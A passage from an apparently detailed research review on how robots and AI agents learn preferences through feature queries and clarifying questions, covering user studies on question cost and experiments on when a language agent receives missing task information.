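Guessing from the description was much better than choosing a path at random, but the model tended to list too many features, and the robot then optimized things the person didn't care about. The demonstration helped most with the laptop and hardly at all with the distance to the person. The results are averages over three seeds, and some of the smaller differences are within the error. The program used the true features to decide when to stop. A real robot couldn't do that, so a person would have to look at the new path and say whether it was right.

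Other systems use a language model to filter an existing list of features. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) use GPT-4 to select which of 29 kinds of object and 81 colors and textures matter for a request such as fetching something that holds water. The robot hides everything else from its camera image and learns to imitate demonstrations, without inferring a reward. GPT-4's selections were similar to those people made by hand and took a fraction of the time.

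The filter in ASQ works similarly. GPT-5.2 reads the task and judges whether a typical person would consider each feature necessary, under instructions to reject any feature whose importance is unclear. In the follow-up, it votes ten times on each feature, and a majority is enough to call the feature irrelevant. The more votes against a feature, the more strongly the robot pulls the feature's weight towards zero. But the votes measure how consistently the model answers, not how many people care about the feature. If one person in ten cares where the apple is, the model can still correctly answer all ten times that a typical person doesn't.

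ASQ also applies its filter before looking at the variances. If someone steered exactly 30 centimetres around the apple in every demonstration, the robot would discard the feature without checking how consistent it was. That consistency would be a good reason to ask about a feature that seems irrelevant.

### Guessing first and asking when unsure

*Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that looks for pairs of demonstrations that differ in a way the request doesn't explain. For example, a person told the robot to sweep food into the sink, and swept around the stove in one scene but straight across it in another. GPT-4 suggests preferences that could explain the difference, such as avoiding hot objects, and gives each a probability. The robot adopts a preference if it is clearly the most probable, but asks the person if the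 probabilities are too evenly spread.

In nine simulated tasks with preferences that most people share, such as picking ripe tomatoes or avoiding knives, the guesses tended to help, though the improvement was statistically significant in only four. In three other tasks, such as picking up someone's favorite food, the answer depends on the individual. GPT-4's probabilities were significantly more spread out on these tasks, so the spread indicated to some extent when the model didn't have the answer.

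Twelve people then stated their preferences for these tasks, and robots that used their answers succeeded more often than robots that guessed. Among the methods that didn't ask, the one that ignored hidden preferences did best, so guessing at them seems not to have helped. The researchers chose their threshold for asking after seeing how GPT-4 responded to these same tasks, so it's unclear how well the threshold would work on others.

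A person may also volunteer the information in an instruction. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, train a robot on demonstrations paired with instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop". The robot describes each moment with 19 numbers, including the positions of its hand, the laptop and the person, and GPT-4o marks the ones that matter for the instruction. The obvious next step is to delete the others, but then a single mistake by the model hides something important for good. Hwang and colleagues add a penalty instead:

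loss = misfit to the demonstrations + λ × change in reward when an unmarked number changes

The penalty factor λ sets how strongly the robot should ignore unmarked numbers, though strong enough evidence from the demonstrations can still override the model's marks. In simulations with 40 preferences for training and 30 for testing, a method without this penalty needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do equally well. Deleting the unmarked numbers worked when the marks were perfect but did badly with GPT-4o's marks, especially with more demonstrations.

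The quality of the marks depended on the instruction. When the instruction was vague, such as "Stay away", GPT-5 first compared the demonstration with the shortest path to try to identify the object the instruction left out.

| Instruction | Marked numbers that mattered | Numbers that mattered and got marked |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 79% | 100% |
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Vague, then clarified by the model | 71% | 88% |

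With a clear instruction, the model marked every relevant feature, and its only errors were marking irrelevant ones. This is the safer kind of error, since Oswal and colleagues found that leaving out a relevant feature does more harm than including an irrelevant one. Clarifying vague instructions mainly removed irrelevant marks, and it improved the learned rewards for preferences the robot hadn't trained on. But the model recovered the right instruction only 76% of the time, in a test with three objects and one relevant feature at a time. The robot could also have asked the person what it should stay away from.

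Hwang and colleagues use language to identify what matters and demonstrations to show how to act. Similarly, *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses corrections in words to specify features and demonstrations to learn their weights.

### When general knowledge is enough

General knowledge is enough when nearly everyone would give the same answer and a mistake about the exceptions does little harm. A language model's guess can then serve as the starting probability in a value-of-information calculation. In the earlier choice between a short path and a detour, asking a question carries a penalty of 1. If 95% of people care about the laptop, a perfect answer is worth only 0.2, so the robot should take the detour without asking.

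In the reverse case, suppose only 5% of people would mind the arm passing over a stack of papers, but for them it would be just as bad as passing the laptop. The robot would take the short path if it didn't ask, and a perfect answer is worth 1.3, which is more than the penalty for asking. A majority vote would count both cases as equally settled and drop the papers from the list, so the robot would never consider asking about them.

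Only the user can say which mug is their favorite or how much extra distance from the laptop is worth a slower delivery. A model can predict that both speed and safety matter to most people without being able to predict how this person trades one against the other. Unusual wishes are harder to handle because the model's predictions may be confident but wrong, and a robot that asks only when the model's confidence is low won't ask about them. The robot may still detect these wishes in the person's demonstrations if it checks the features that the model dismissed. Asking about each of these features separately would soon take more effort than it was worth, but one open question, such as "Is there anything else on the table I should keep away from?", can cover them all.

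## Studies with people: can they answer, and what does it cost them

The simulated people in the last two sections knew their own weights, understood every question and answered instantly. Experiments with real participants can test whether people understand a feature query, how long they take to answer, and whether their answers improve the AI's behavior. The teaching experiments are small, with 10 to 36 participants, and several of them tell participants which preferences to teach. This makes the results easy to score, but those experiments can't test what happens when people don't know what they want.

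### What people ask and how quickly they answer

Cakmak and Thomaz first studied which questions people ask when they are the learners. Twelve people watched two videos of each of four tasks. The researchers disguised the tasks with colored shapes and blocks so that nobody could rely on experience. Making a sandwich, for example, became stacking circles of certain sizes and colors. Participants had to ask at least three questions about each task and then perform it. Each person asked roughly 41 questions in 25 minutes. Of these, 82% were feature queries, 14% were label queries and 4% were demonstration queries.

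People asked whether a feature must have a certain value in 35% of their feature queries, whether it mattered at all in 28%, and whether it may have a certain value in 27%. Only 10% were open questions about what values were possible. People used an action or gesture with 59% of their feature queries, such as holding up a green circle while asking whether the top one had to be green.

The experiment probably encouraged feature queries. Participants could replay the videos freely, so they had little need for another demonstration. The disguise left them unsure whether color or size meant anything, and they couldn't ask what a task was for. The 82% is good evidence that people find feature queries natural, but not that these queries teach the most.

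In a second experiment, 18 people guided the arm of a robot called Simon to teach it to pour cereal, add salt and pour soda. After two demonstrations of a task, Simon asked two questions that the researchers had written in advance. Thirteen participants ranked the feature queries as the smartest, three chose the label queries and two chose the demonstration queries. Participants disagreed about which kind was most informative to the robot. Ten found label queries the easiest to answer, but the differences in ease could be due to chance.

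Looking smart is somewhat useful to a robot, because in earlier work by the same group people sometimes ignored questions they thought were bad. But each kind of question came with its own task, so people may partly have been ranking the tasks. Both feature queries were also about permitted values, so Simon never asked whether a feature mattered.

The researchers timed both the questions and the answers. The totals in this table add the unrounded averages.

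| Kind of question | Robot asks | Person answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label query | 14.1 s | 3.3 s | 17.4 s |
| Demonstration query | 7.4 s | 24.1 s | 31.4 s |
| Feature query | 9.6 s | 7.2 s | 16.7 s |
| Feature query, without outliers | 9.6 s | 4.1 s | 13.6 s |

People answered label queries fastest, but Simon, the robot, had to perform a whole pouring motion to ask one. Counting the time to ask and to answer, feature queries took slightly less time than label queries and about half as much time as demonstration queries. A faster robot would shorten label queries the most.

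The outliers were non-native English speakers who didn't understand a feature query, so the experimenter had to repeat it. The lower figure is a fair estimate for someone who understands the question at once, but the higher one is more realistic for a mixed group of users because it includes explaining confusing questions.

Quick answers can also leave out conditions. Fifteen of the 18 participants answered the feature queries with a plain yes or no, but one explained afterwards that the question about pouring from different heights couldn't be answered that way because it depended. Another had said yes to a way of pouring cereal, and mentioned only in the questionnaire that the box had to be full for it to work. Cakmak and Thomaz therefore recommend building robots that can understand answers such as "sometimes". The coffee arm could miss a condition in the same way if someone thinking of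 a cup with a lid says it may pass 20 centimetres from the laptop.

### Whether the answers lead to better behavior

Simon didn't learn from the answers, so that experiment can't show whether they were useful. Basu and colleagues tested whether such answers help with ten students who had at least a year of driving experience. Each student answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 that came with a feature query, which they could skip if unsure. The researchers learned one reward from each set of answers, then showed the student how a car would drive under each reward in ten new traffic situations.

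The students chose the driving learned with feature queries 74% of the time. They also rated it significantly higher on matching what they wanted and expected, on whether they would like to ride in the car, and on combining safety with efficiency. Because the students taught their own preferences and judged the results themselves, this is some of the most direct evidence that answers about features can help.

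It is less clear how much of the advantage came from the feature queries, because with them the car could collect up to 40 answers instead of 20 and also chose different pairs of paths. The earlier pilot study has the same problem. In that study, β for the comparisons rose from 1.6 to 5.65 with feature queries. If two paths differ in reward by 0.4, that change raises the share of correct choices from 65% to 91%.

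People in the pilot thought the feature queries had helped them compare, rating this 6.0 out of 7 on average. Thinking about why one path is better may well make people more careful. But the car also picked easier pairs, which alone could explain the improvement. A study could separate the two explanations by showing two groups the same pairs and asking only one group the feature queries. Without such a test, the 74% is evidence for the whole method, including its choice of pairs.

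### Naming the feature the robot is unsure about

Merker and colleagues tested whether people teach better when a robot names the feature it is unsure about. Twelve people guided a real robot arm by hand as it carried a mug across a table. The robot had already learned from a fixed set of demonstrations that neglected either the laptop or the person. It then asked for three more demonstrations, either without giving guidance, after carrying out the path it had learned so far, or after naming the neglected feature. Every participant tried all three methods.

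The researchers scored the learned rewards on a scale where 1 is the full range between the worst and best test paths. Naming the feature improved the score by 0.021 on average, whereas the score fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 when the robot showed its path. The difference is statistically clear but small, at about 4% of the range.

These figures compare whole methods. When the robot named a feature, the learning program also assumed that people had paid attention to that feature and not to the others. It didn't assume this in the other two conditions, where people's focus was unknown. The researchers then repeated the learning with the assumption switched on or off for everyone.

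| How the program treated the new demonstrations | Feature named | No guidance | Robot showed its path |
|---|---|---|---|
| As focused on the neglected feature | +0.021 | Not significantly different from naming | Not significantly different from naming |
| Like any other demonstrations | −0.017 | −0.018 | −0.016 |

The benefit therefore came from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations, since naming the feature didn't make them better for an ordinary learner. Naming the feature did justify that interpretation. A robot that simply assumed people would focus on the neglected feature might have done nearly as well in this study, though 12 participants are too few to rule out a real difference.

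When the robot named a feature, people overwhelmingly reported emphasizing it, and the other features varied more in their demonstrations. After watching the robot's path, people often misidentified the feature it had trouble with. Someone who sees the mug pass close to a laptop can't necessarily tell whether the robot is ignoring the laptop or avoiding something else.

The study's design favored naming. The researchers told participants, and reminded them before each condition, that the mug should stay upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people, so nobody could reply that the laptop didn't matter. The robot also always named the right feature. If it had named the wrong one, it would have drawn attention away from the feature that needed it and then misinterpreted the demonstrations. Finally, participants were making up for gaps in a fixed set of demonstrations, not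 for their own oversights, which may be harder to notice.

In their follow-up, Merker and colleagues had another 12 people compare simulated paths. The robot started with either the belief it had formed from the flawed demonstrations or the edited belief described in the last section, and it either named the neglected feature or didn't. Each participant tried all four combinations and, in each, answered ten comparisons about each of two neglected features.

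Both the edited belief and naming the feature significantly improved the learned reward after ten comparisons, and together they helped more than expected from their separate effects. This makes sense because the edited belief leads the robot to show paths that differ in the neglected feature, and naming that feature leads people to judge the paths by it. With only one of these, the robot may ask about the laptop while the person judges the paths by the cup.

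Participants again knew the objectives, and they had seen three good paths before they started. The researchers gave the robot the correct diagnosis in every condition, so the result shows how much naming and editing help when the diagnosis is perfect. Errors in diagnosis would reduce the benefit. The study stopped at ten comparisons for each feature, so it can't show whether people would eventually give the named feature too much weight, as the simulated person did. One participant was unsure how much more weight to give that feature than the others, which suggests that people don't ignore the other features as the simulated person did.

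### How much effort the questions take

Merker and colleagues measured effort with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on demands including mental and physical effort, time pressure and frustration. In the study with the real arm, naming the feature made no detectable difference to overall workload; people still had to move the same arm along much the same route. Demonstrations averaged 16.6 seconds with the feature named, 17.3 without guidance and 14.6 after the robot had shown its path.

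The participants didn't clearly prefer any method either. Five liked having the feature named, five liked seeing the robot's path, and two liked having no guidance. Some who preferred seeing the path said it gave them something concrete to fix. But seeing the path often led people to correct the wrong feature, so their preferences weren't a reliable guide to which method worked. A robot could show its path and also name the feature it is unsure about.

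In the comparison study, naming the feature reduced workload. People also found the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer, though they didn't feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn. The edited belief had no detectable effect on workload. It improved the robot's calculations, but participants still had to choose between two paths.

Merker and colleagues then compared workload across the two studies, using only the conditions in which the robot named the feature.

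| Workload, from 0 to 100 | Comparisons | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 |
| Overall | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| Overall, without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 |

Only the difference in physical demand is statistically significant. Comparisons spare people the work of moving a robot arm, but there is no good evidence that they are easier mentally. The two studies involved different people and different amounts of teaching, with ten comparisons per feature in one and three demonstrations in the other. For someone with limited strength or movement, the physical difference could still determine which method they can use.

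Asking about every feature can be a burden even when each question is easy. Peng and colleagues recruited 36 people online and split them into three groups of 12. The researchers supplied six reward functions, and everyone judged five pairs of mushrooms under each, 30 in all. The first group only chose the better mushroom, the second also compared the two on each feature, and the third also described which features were important.

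People who compared every feature took longer, were more frustrated and found it harder to describe their preferences than those who only chose a mushroom. This isn't surprising, because with six features they had to make 210 choices instead of 30. Asking once for each reward function whether each feature matters would have taken 36 answers, but revealed less about which values people liked.

The group that described the important features showed no significant increase in difficulty, frustration or time. Peng and colleagues conclude that describing what matters is more natural than giving feedback on everything. However, the paper lists the descriptions as an addition to the feature comparisons. If so, this group had more to do, and it is unclear why they found the task easier. With 12 people in each group, some of the difference could reflect which people were in which group.

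When Peng and colleagues trained reward models on participants' answers, the method that used both feature comparisons and descriptions needed the fewest pairs, especially when few features mattered. But the researchers had given participants the reward functions and taught them to calculate each mushroom's score, so the study tests whether people can communicate weights they have been given. Outside an experiment, people would first have to work out their own weights.

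### Whether people know what drives their choices

The main objection to feature queries is that people may not know the answers. Psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made a famous case for this doubt in 1977. A person might choose a path because it looks smooth, then sincerely say they chose it to avoid the laptop. A robot that relied on this explanation would learn the wrong reward.

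Researchers can test self-knowledge by having people make many choices between options that differ in several ways. They calculate the weights that best predict those choices and compare them with the weights people say they used. According to *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, earlier work that measured weights in two ways typically found correlations between 0.40 and 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship.

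More recent results are somewhat better. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran five studies for *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. They also allowed for people who used a shortcut instead of weighing everything up. The average correlation between stated and calculated weights ranged from 0.57 to 0.86. Between a third and a half of participants correctly reported every aspect of their method, two to three times as many as expected by chance. Decision scientists had predicted that people would know substantially less about their own weights. Morris and colleagues caution that these were controlled settings.

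A student thesis by Farber (2026) suggests the opposite. Its 471 participants each made 27 choices between pairs of foods and ranked nine attributes by importance. Only 12.9% gave the top rank to the attribute that their choices suggested mattered most to them. Picking an attribute at random would give 11.1%.

That very poor result may understate people's self-knowledge, because 27 choices are not much evidence for estimating nine weights. The calculation may often have picked the wrong attribute, and then even someone with perfect self-knowledge would have counted as mistaken. The test is also strict, because people can easily misorder two attributes that matter almost equally to them. A robot that only has to find out whether the laptop matters at all doesn't need the order.

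How much self-knowledge is enough depends on the decision. A rough calculation can connect these correlations to the earlier choice between a short path and a detour. If stated and true weights both follow bell curves with a correlation of r, people correctly report whether a feature matters more or less to them than a typical one with probability

½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

The last column of the table uses this as the chance of a correct answer to "Does distance to the laptop matter?" The column gives the question's value before subtracting the cost of asking, which was 1 in that example.

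| Correlation | Correct answers | Value of the laptop question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 63% | 0 |
| 0.57 | 69% | 0 |
| 0.70 | 75% | 0.1 |
| 0.86 | 83% | 1.0 |

By this estimate, only people at the top of the range know themselves well enough for asking to work as well as not asking. The estimate is probably too pessimistic for relevance tests, because people should find it easier to recognize a feature they care about strongly or not at all than one they care about moderately. Still, it shows that a robot shouldn't assume its user is 90% reliable without checking.

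Treating choices as the truth is also a problem, because the coffee arm has to learn what the person wants, which isn't always what guided their past behavior. If someone forgot about the laptop while demonstrating but says that it matters, a study of self-knowledge would count that correct statement as an error.

Conversely, someone may say they don't mind how long the coffee takes but choose the faster path every time. Their choices are then probably the better guide. When words and behavior disagree, the robot can show two paths that differ only in the disputed feature, name that feature, and let the person decide. Because the person is now thinking about the feature, forgetting it or wrongly explaining a past choice should have little effect on the answer.

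A learner can also allow for mistakes in people's answers. From their pilot study, Basu and colleagues estimated a β of 3.8 for answers to feature queries, well above zero. This is encouraging, but the estimate comes from only a few people and doesn't account for consistent mistakes like those of the simulated person who always named the laptop.

People are likely to be best at choosing relevant features when they understand them. Bullard and colleagues cite earlier work in which people chose the features a program should use to recognize objects. When the features were intuitive, the program did at least as well with people's choices as with those selected by an algorithm. This supports asking people about intuitive features, such as distance to a laptop, but not about features like the angle of a robot's fourth joint.

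### Who decides when the robot asks

Even good questions can become annoying if there are too many of them. In 2010, two years before the experiment with cereal and soda, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, had 24 people teach Simon to recognize arrangements of paper shapes. A "house", for example, was any pink triangle on top of any square. Each participant taught Simon under four rules:

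- Simon never asked anything.
- It asked after every example.
- It asked only when the teacher's last example had taught it nothing, or when few useful examples were left.
- It asked only when the teacher said, "Do you have any questions?"

These were label queries. Simon asked the teacher to swap one of the shapes, and the teacher could then say whether the new arrangement still counted as a house.

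Without questions, only six of the 24 teachers taught the arrangement exactly. Accuracy was significantly better under all three rules that let Simon ask, with no significant differences among the three. People overestimated how much Simon had learned when it asked no questions, which can make them stop teaching too early. When Simon did ask, they underestimated how much it had learned and kept teaching after it had finished learning, so the sessions were not significantly shorter.

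People felt less in control when the robot asked questions constantly. On a scale from 1 (the teacher has complete control) to 7 (the robot does), they rated constant questioning 4.46 on average, significantly higher than the other rules. Some felt bombarded or sidelined, while others liked not having to think. Overall, people considered it the easiest way to teach.

When they had to choose, two thirds of participants preferred inviting Simon's questions to letting it decide when to ask. The others said that letting Simon decide took less effort or felt more balanced. However, some people forgot to invite questions. A home robot might therefore wait for an invitation by default but ask anyway when a mistake would be serious.

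People answered a larger share of Simon's questions when it asked constantly than when it asked less often, the opposite of what Cakmak and colleagues expected. This is probably because Simon's questions under the other two rules were more often uninformative, and people noticed. Teachers may also have settled into their own plan by the time a rare question came. So asking less often is not enough to make people cooperate, because they also have to see the point of the question.

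Simon's first session never included questions, so practice may explain some of the later improvement. Each rule also went with a different arrangement of shapes, and participants found some arrangements easier than others. The preference for inviting questions may not apply to feature queries, since a robot usually needs far fewer of them.

People also draw conclusions from what a robot asks. In *Here's What I've Learned*, Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) give the example of a robot that knows where to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. The most informative comparison may include a path that doesn't stack the dishes at all, so the person wrongly concludes that the robot hasn't learned to stack. In simulations and studies with people, they found that a robot could avoid misleading comparisons and learn just as quickly. A robot that uses a feature query avoids this confusion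 more directly by telling the person that it is unsure about the height.

### The cost of interrupting someone

The people timed in these studies were already paying attention to the robot. In the cereal and soda experiment, participants invited each question by asking Simon whether it had any. The average answer time of 7.2 seconds therefore leaves out the time needed to notice a question, stop another task and return to it afterwards. For someone at work, that could easily take longer than answering.

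This affects how a robot should group its questions. Suppose a person needs 30 seconds to recover from an interruption, however many questions the robot asks during it, and 7.2 seconds to answer each question. Four questions asked separately then take 149 seconds of the person's time, while the same four asked together take 59.

It can even be worth asking a question that may turn out to be unnecessary. In the earlier example with two possible problems, the robot asked about the laptop first and needed to ask about the person only 70% of the time. If people need no time to recover from an interruption, asking one question at a time is quicker, averaging 12 seconds compared with 14 for asking both at once. If they need 30 seconds to recover from each interruption, asking one at a time averages 63 seconds, while asking both at once takes 44. A robot that counts only the time spent answering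 will therefore interrupt too often.

Tsvilodub and colleagues instead study how people decide whether to ask someone else. In their experiment, which used instructions such as fetching a pot, people were more willing to ask when there were two cabinets than when there was one, but a third cabinet made no further difference. People therefore seem to ask once there is any real doubt, rather than asking more as doubt grows. Their willingness to open a particular cabinet did keep falling as the number of cabinets grew, but some of that drop is unavoidable because their overall willingness to act is split among more cabinets.

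For the experiment in which people answered questions such as "What drinks do you have?", the researchers fitted a model of when people ask back. It uses expected regret, which is the same quantity as the value of a perfect answer. With the average fitted values, the model is

P(ask) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−3.6 × (expected regret − 0.18)))

A reply that fits the customer's wishes exactly is worth 1, one that misses them is worth 0, and listing everything is worth 1 minus the effort. The model estimates that effort at 0.32 for a long list and 0.11 for a short one.

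| Situation | Best reply without asking | Expected regret | Chance of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long list, taste unknown | List everything | 0.32 | 62% |
| Long list, taste fairly clear | List the likely kind | 0.17 | 49% |
| Short list, taste unknown | List everything | 0.11 | 44% |
| Short list, taste fairly clear | List everything | 0.11 | 44% |

The model fitted people's choices significantly better than versions that left out either the effort of a long list or the uncertainty. With a short list, the customer's taste doesn't affect the chance of asking, because the bartender's best reply is to list everything either way.

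People are equally likely to ask or not at 0.18, so this value could represent the drawbacks of asking. But Tsvilodub and colleagues did not vary those drawbacks. They point out that a question takes time, delays the action and can make the person asking look incompetent. Their participants also imagined the situations rather than experiencing them, and the customer at the bar was already waiting for a reply. The same question would presumably have to be more useful before people would interrupt someone's phone call to ask it.

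## Controlled experiments on when a language agent gets its answer

For the people in the last section, the main drawback of a question was the time it took them. A language agent that asks late creates another problem, because it has already done work based on a guess. Gulati and colleagues measured the effect of this delay by controlling when the agent got its answer. They removed information from a task, let the agent start work, and supplied the missing information at a point they had chosen in advance.

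### How the researchers controlled the timing

The tasks come from *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a collection of instructions with details deleted. The missing details concern the goal (what to deliver), the input (which data to use), constraints (rules and thresholds) or context. Pu and colleagues also ran agents on the incomplete instructions to see whether each gap mattered. Among the 84 tasks in the timing experiment, the gap caused failure in 37 and a valid but unintended result in 28. The agents succeeded anyway in the other 19, so an answer could improve little there. At least 20 of the 84 tasks lacked two of these kinds of information.

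The experiments use 36 short tasks with software tools from MCP-Atlas (6 to 20 actions), 30 office tasks in a simulated company from TheAgentCompany (6 to 49 actions), and 18 code repairs from SWE-Bench Pro (1 to 121 actions). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted all of them, and DeepSeek V3.2 attempted only the MCP-Atlas tasks.

Each model did each task three times under each of seven conditions, 6,048 runs in all:

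- With the complete instruction. The average number of actions in these runs sets the task's usual length for that model.
- With the incomplete instruction and no answer.
- With the incomplete instruction and a message containing the missing detail after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the usual length.

A typical message was "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." For a task that usually takes 12 actions, the message arrived at action 1, 3, 6, 8 or 10. The agents could not ask for this information. A model passed a task if at least one of its three attempts succeeded, which is more lenient than the single attempt most users would give it.

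### Why a late answer should be worth less

Gulati and colleagues explain the effect of delay through "commitment", the fraction of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information:

value of the answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − commitment at time t)

The value of an answer is how much it improves the success rate. Suppose the agent with the quarterly report succeeds 80% of the time if it knows from the start which quarters the user means and 40% if it never finds out. The answer is then worth 40 percentage points at the start. If six of the agent's first ten actions depended on the kind of quarter, commitment is 0.6, and after those actions the answer can add at most 40 × 0.4 = 16 points.

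The researchers therefore predicted that answers about the goal or context would lose value quickly, because an early choice of approach shapes everything after it. They expected answers about inputs to lose value more gradually, since only some steps use the data. They also expected that learning about constraints late would be disruptive, because the agent may have to undo work that broke a rule it didn't know about.

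The formula illustrates commitment better than it measures it. Ten more actions unrelated to quarters would lower commitment to 6/20 = 0.3 and raise the limit to 28 points, even though the agent had undone nothing. Defining commitment as the share of the task's quarter-dependent work that is finished would avoid this problem. The researchers didn't estimate commitment for actual runs, so their results test the predicted shapes of the curves, not the formula itself.

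Counting actions may also make an agent seem to commit to a guess later than it does. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted a coding agent many times from intermediate points in 47 failed runs and recorded how often it still succeeded. The largest drop in its chance of success came a median of 28% of the way through. In 35 of the 47 runs, this drop came at or before the first edit to the code, usually while the agent was only reading. The agent had adopted a wrong diagnosis before it changed anything. The 28% is only a rough guide to when an agent settles on a guess about a missing requirement, because these tasks had no information removed and the loss was spread over several steps in 30 runs.

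### What an answer was worth at each point

The table gives the share of tasks passed, averaged over models. It leaves out context, where the samples were very small, and constraints on TheAgentCompany, where no agent succeeded.

| Benchmark and missing information | No answer | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Complete instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
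| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| MCP-Atlas, constraint | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
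| TheAgentCompany, input | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The goal row for MCP-Atlas shows the steepest fall. An answer at 10% was almost as good as a complete instruction, but three quarters of the benefit was gone by 30%, and all of it by 70%. In one task, the user wanted data "in a format suitable for spreadsheet analysis", and without an answer the models produced JSON, a format for programs. They used the right format from the start if they were told early that the user wanted CSV. When the answer came at the halfway point, two of the three models described had to discard three to five actions, and when it came at 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

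Gulati and colleagues' results only weakly support their conclusion that goal answers lose nearly all their value after 10% of the work, while input answers keep theirs until about 50%. On MCP-Atlas, complete input information added 24 points. An input answer at 10% recovered 13 of these, but one at 30% or 50% recovered only 3, an eighth of the possible benefit. Goal answers at 30% recovered a quarter of theirs. On SWE-Bench Pro, both kinds of answer were still useful at 90%, so the benchmark seems to matter more than the kind of information.

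One likely reason for the flat curve is that an agent can revise code without starting again. The design probably contributes too, since some SWE-Bench Pro tasks usually take a single action, in which case all five messages arrive at the same moment. The messages may also have served as reminders. When input information arrived at the 10% point, agents passed every task, but they passed only 83% when the same information was in the original instruction. The researchers suggest that this difference may be due to chance or to a separate message being more prominent.

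An answer can also lose value because the agent no longer needs it. When a request mentioned "the customer database" without naming a table, agents searched the database and eventually found the right table. A falling curve alone therefore doesn't show whether the answer came too late because the agent had already committed to a choice, or was redundant because the agent had found the information itself.

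The samples are small. The MCP-Atlas goal row uses 18 combinations of a task and a model, with 14 passes at 10%, 9 at 30% and 7 at 70%. Several combinations share a task, so they aren't independent. The paper's sample sizes for the other two benchmarks are inconsistent. It lists 130 combinations for TheAgentCompany, but 30 tasks and three models make only 90. Perhaps tasks with two missing details count twice.

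In the researchers' significance tests, answers about goals or constraints clearly beat no answer only when the missing information caused the task to fail and the answer came within the first 30% of the task. Answers about input or context did not significantly beat no answer at any point.

The models tended to pass and fail the same tasks. Rank correlations between models were 0.78 to 0.87 on TheAgentCompany and 0.34 to 0.67 over all three benchmarks. Gulati and colleagues take this as evidence that the best timing depends mainly on the task. But similar correlations would also appear if the models found the same tasks hard, even if timing had no effect.

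### Whether late answers do harm

The researchers claim in their abstract that delaying any kind of answer past the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking. Their constraint results contradict this. On SWE-Bench Pro, the agent had a pass rate of 0.68 when it received the constraint 90% of the way through, compared with 0.56 when it never received it. The other three kinds of information also helped on that benchmark at both 70% and 90%. Across all benchmarks and kinds of information, the paper reports 22 averages for answers given at 70% or 90%. Twelve are above the average for no answer, four equal it and six are below it.

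The clearest case of apparent harm is input information given at 90% on MCP-Atlas, where the pass rate was 0.25, compared with 0.33 for runs without an answer. That is 7 passes out of 28 instead of about 9, so chance could easily explain the difference.

Late answers can still cause trouble. In one office task, agents learned halfway through that all figures in a budget report had to be in thousands. Some rescaled the finished report and introduced rounding errors, which lowered their partial scores. The researchers had predicted this kind of disruption for constraints but had few chances to measure it. On MCP-Atlas, agents scored 0.12 with or without the constraint in the original instruction, so its timing could hardly matter. Agents succeeded on none of TheAgentCompany's constraint tasks, so the researchers could test the prediction only on SWE-Bench Pro, where late constraints helped.

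Every answer in the experiment was also correct and immediate. The agent didn't have to notice that information was missing or word a question, and nobody had to stop other work to reply. The results are therefore closer to an upper limit on what asking can achieve than to what a user would see. Newer models have since replaced all four in the experiment and may be better at repairing work based on a wrong guess.

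### When agents could choose the moment

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions in which agents could ask a simulated user questions. Three models each did 100 sessions on seven incomplete tasks from TheAgentCompany.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of first question | Total questions | Sessions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% | 89 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% | 23 | 11% |
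| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – | 0 | Not reported |

These rates are low given that the prompt warned agents that critical information might be missing and told them to ask the user for it. Gemini never asked. The researchers call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", but every task lacked information, so asking in half the sessions isn't obviously too much. GPT-5.2 asked more specific questions than Claude and succeeded less often, but the models differ in too many other ways to attribute this to its questions.

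The claim that the agents asked too late is harder to support. The recommended window for goal questions, the first 10% of the work, comes mainly from MCP-Atlas. These sessions used TheAgentCompany, where goal answers didn't raise the pass rate at any point. For input questions, GPT-5.2's timing of 43% is within the researchers' window of about 50%.

The percentages in the first experiment are also based on a task's usual length, while here they are based on the actual length of the session, so an agent that asks in its first action and gives up after its second counts as having asked at 50%.

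### Other experiments that vary the timing

At least two studies had already done something close to varying when a clarification arrives, which Gulati and colleagues say no earlier work did. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) inserted new information at different points in a model's reasoning about mathematics and programming problems. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which came a month before the forced-answer experiment, interrupted agents on 165 web tasks to supply a detail missing from the request.

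| Model | No update | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
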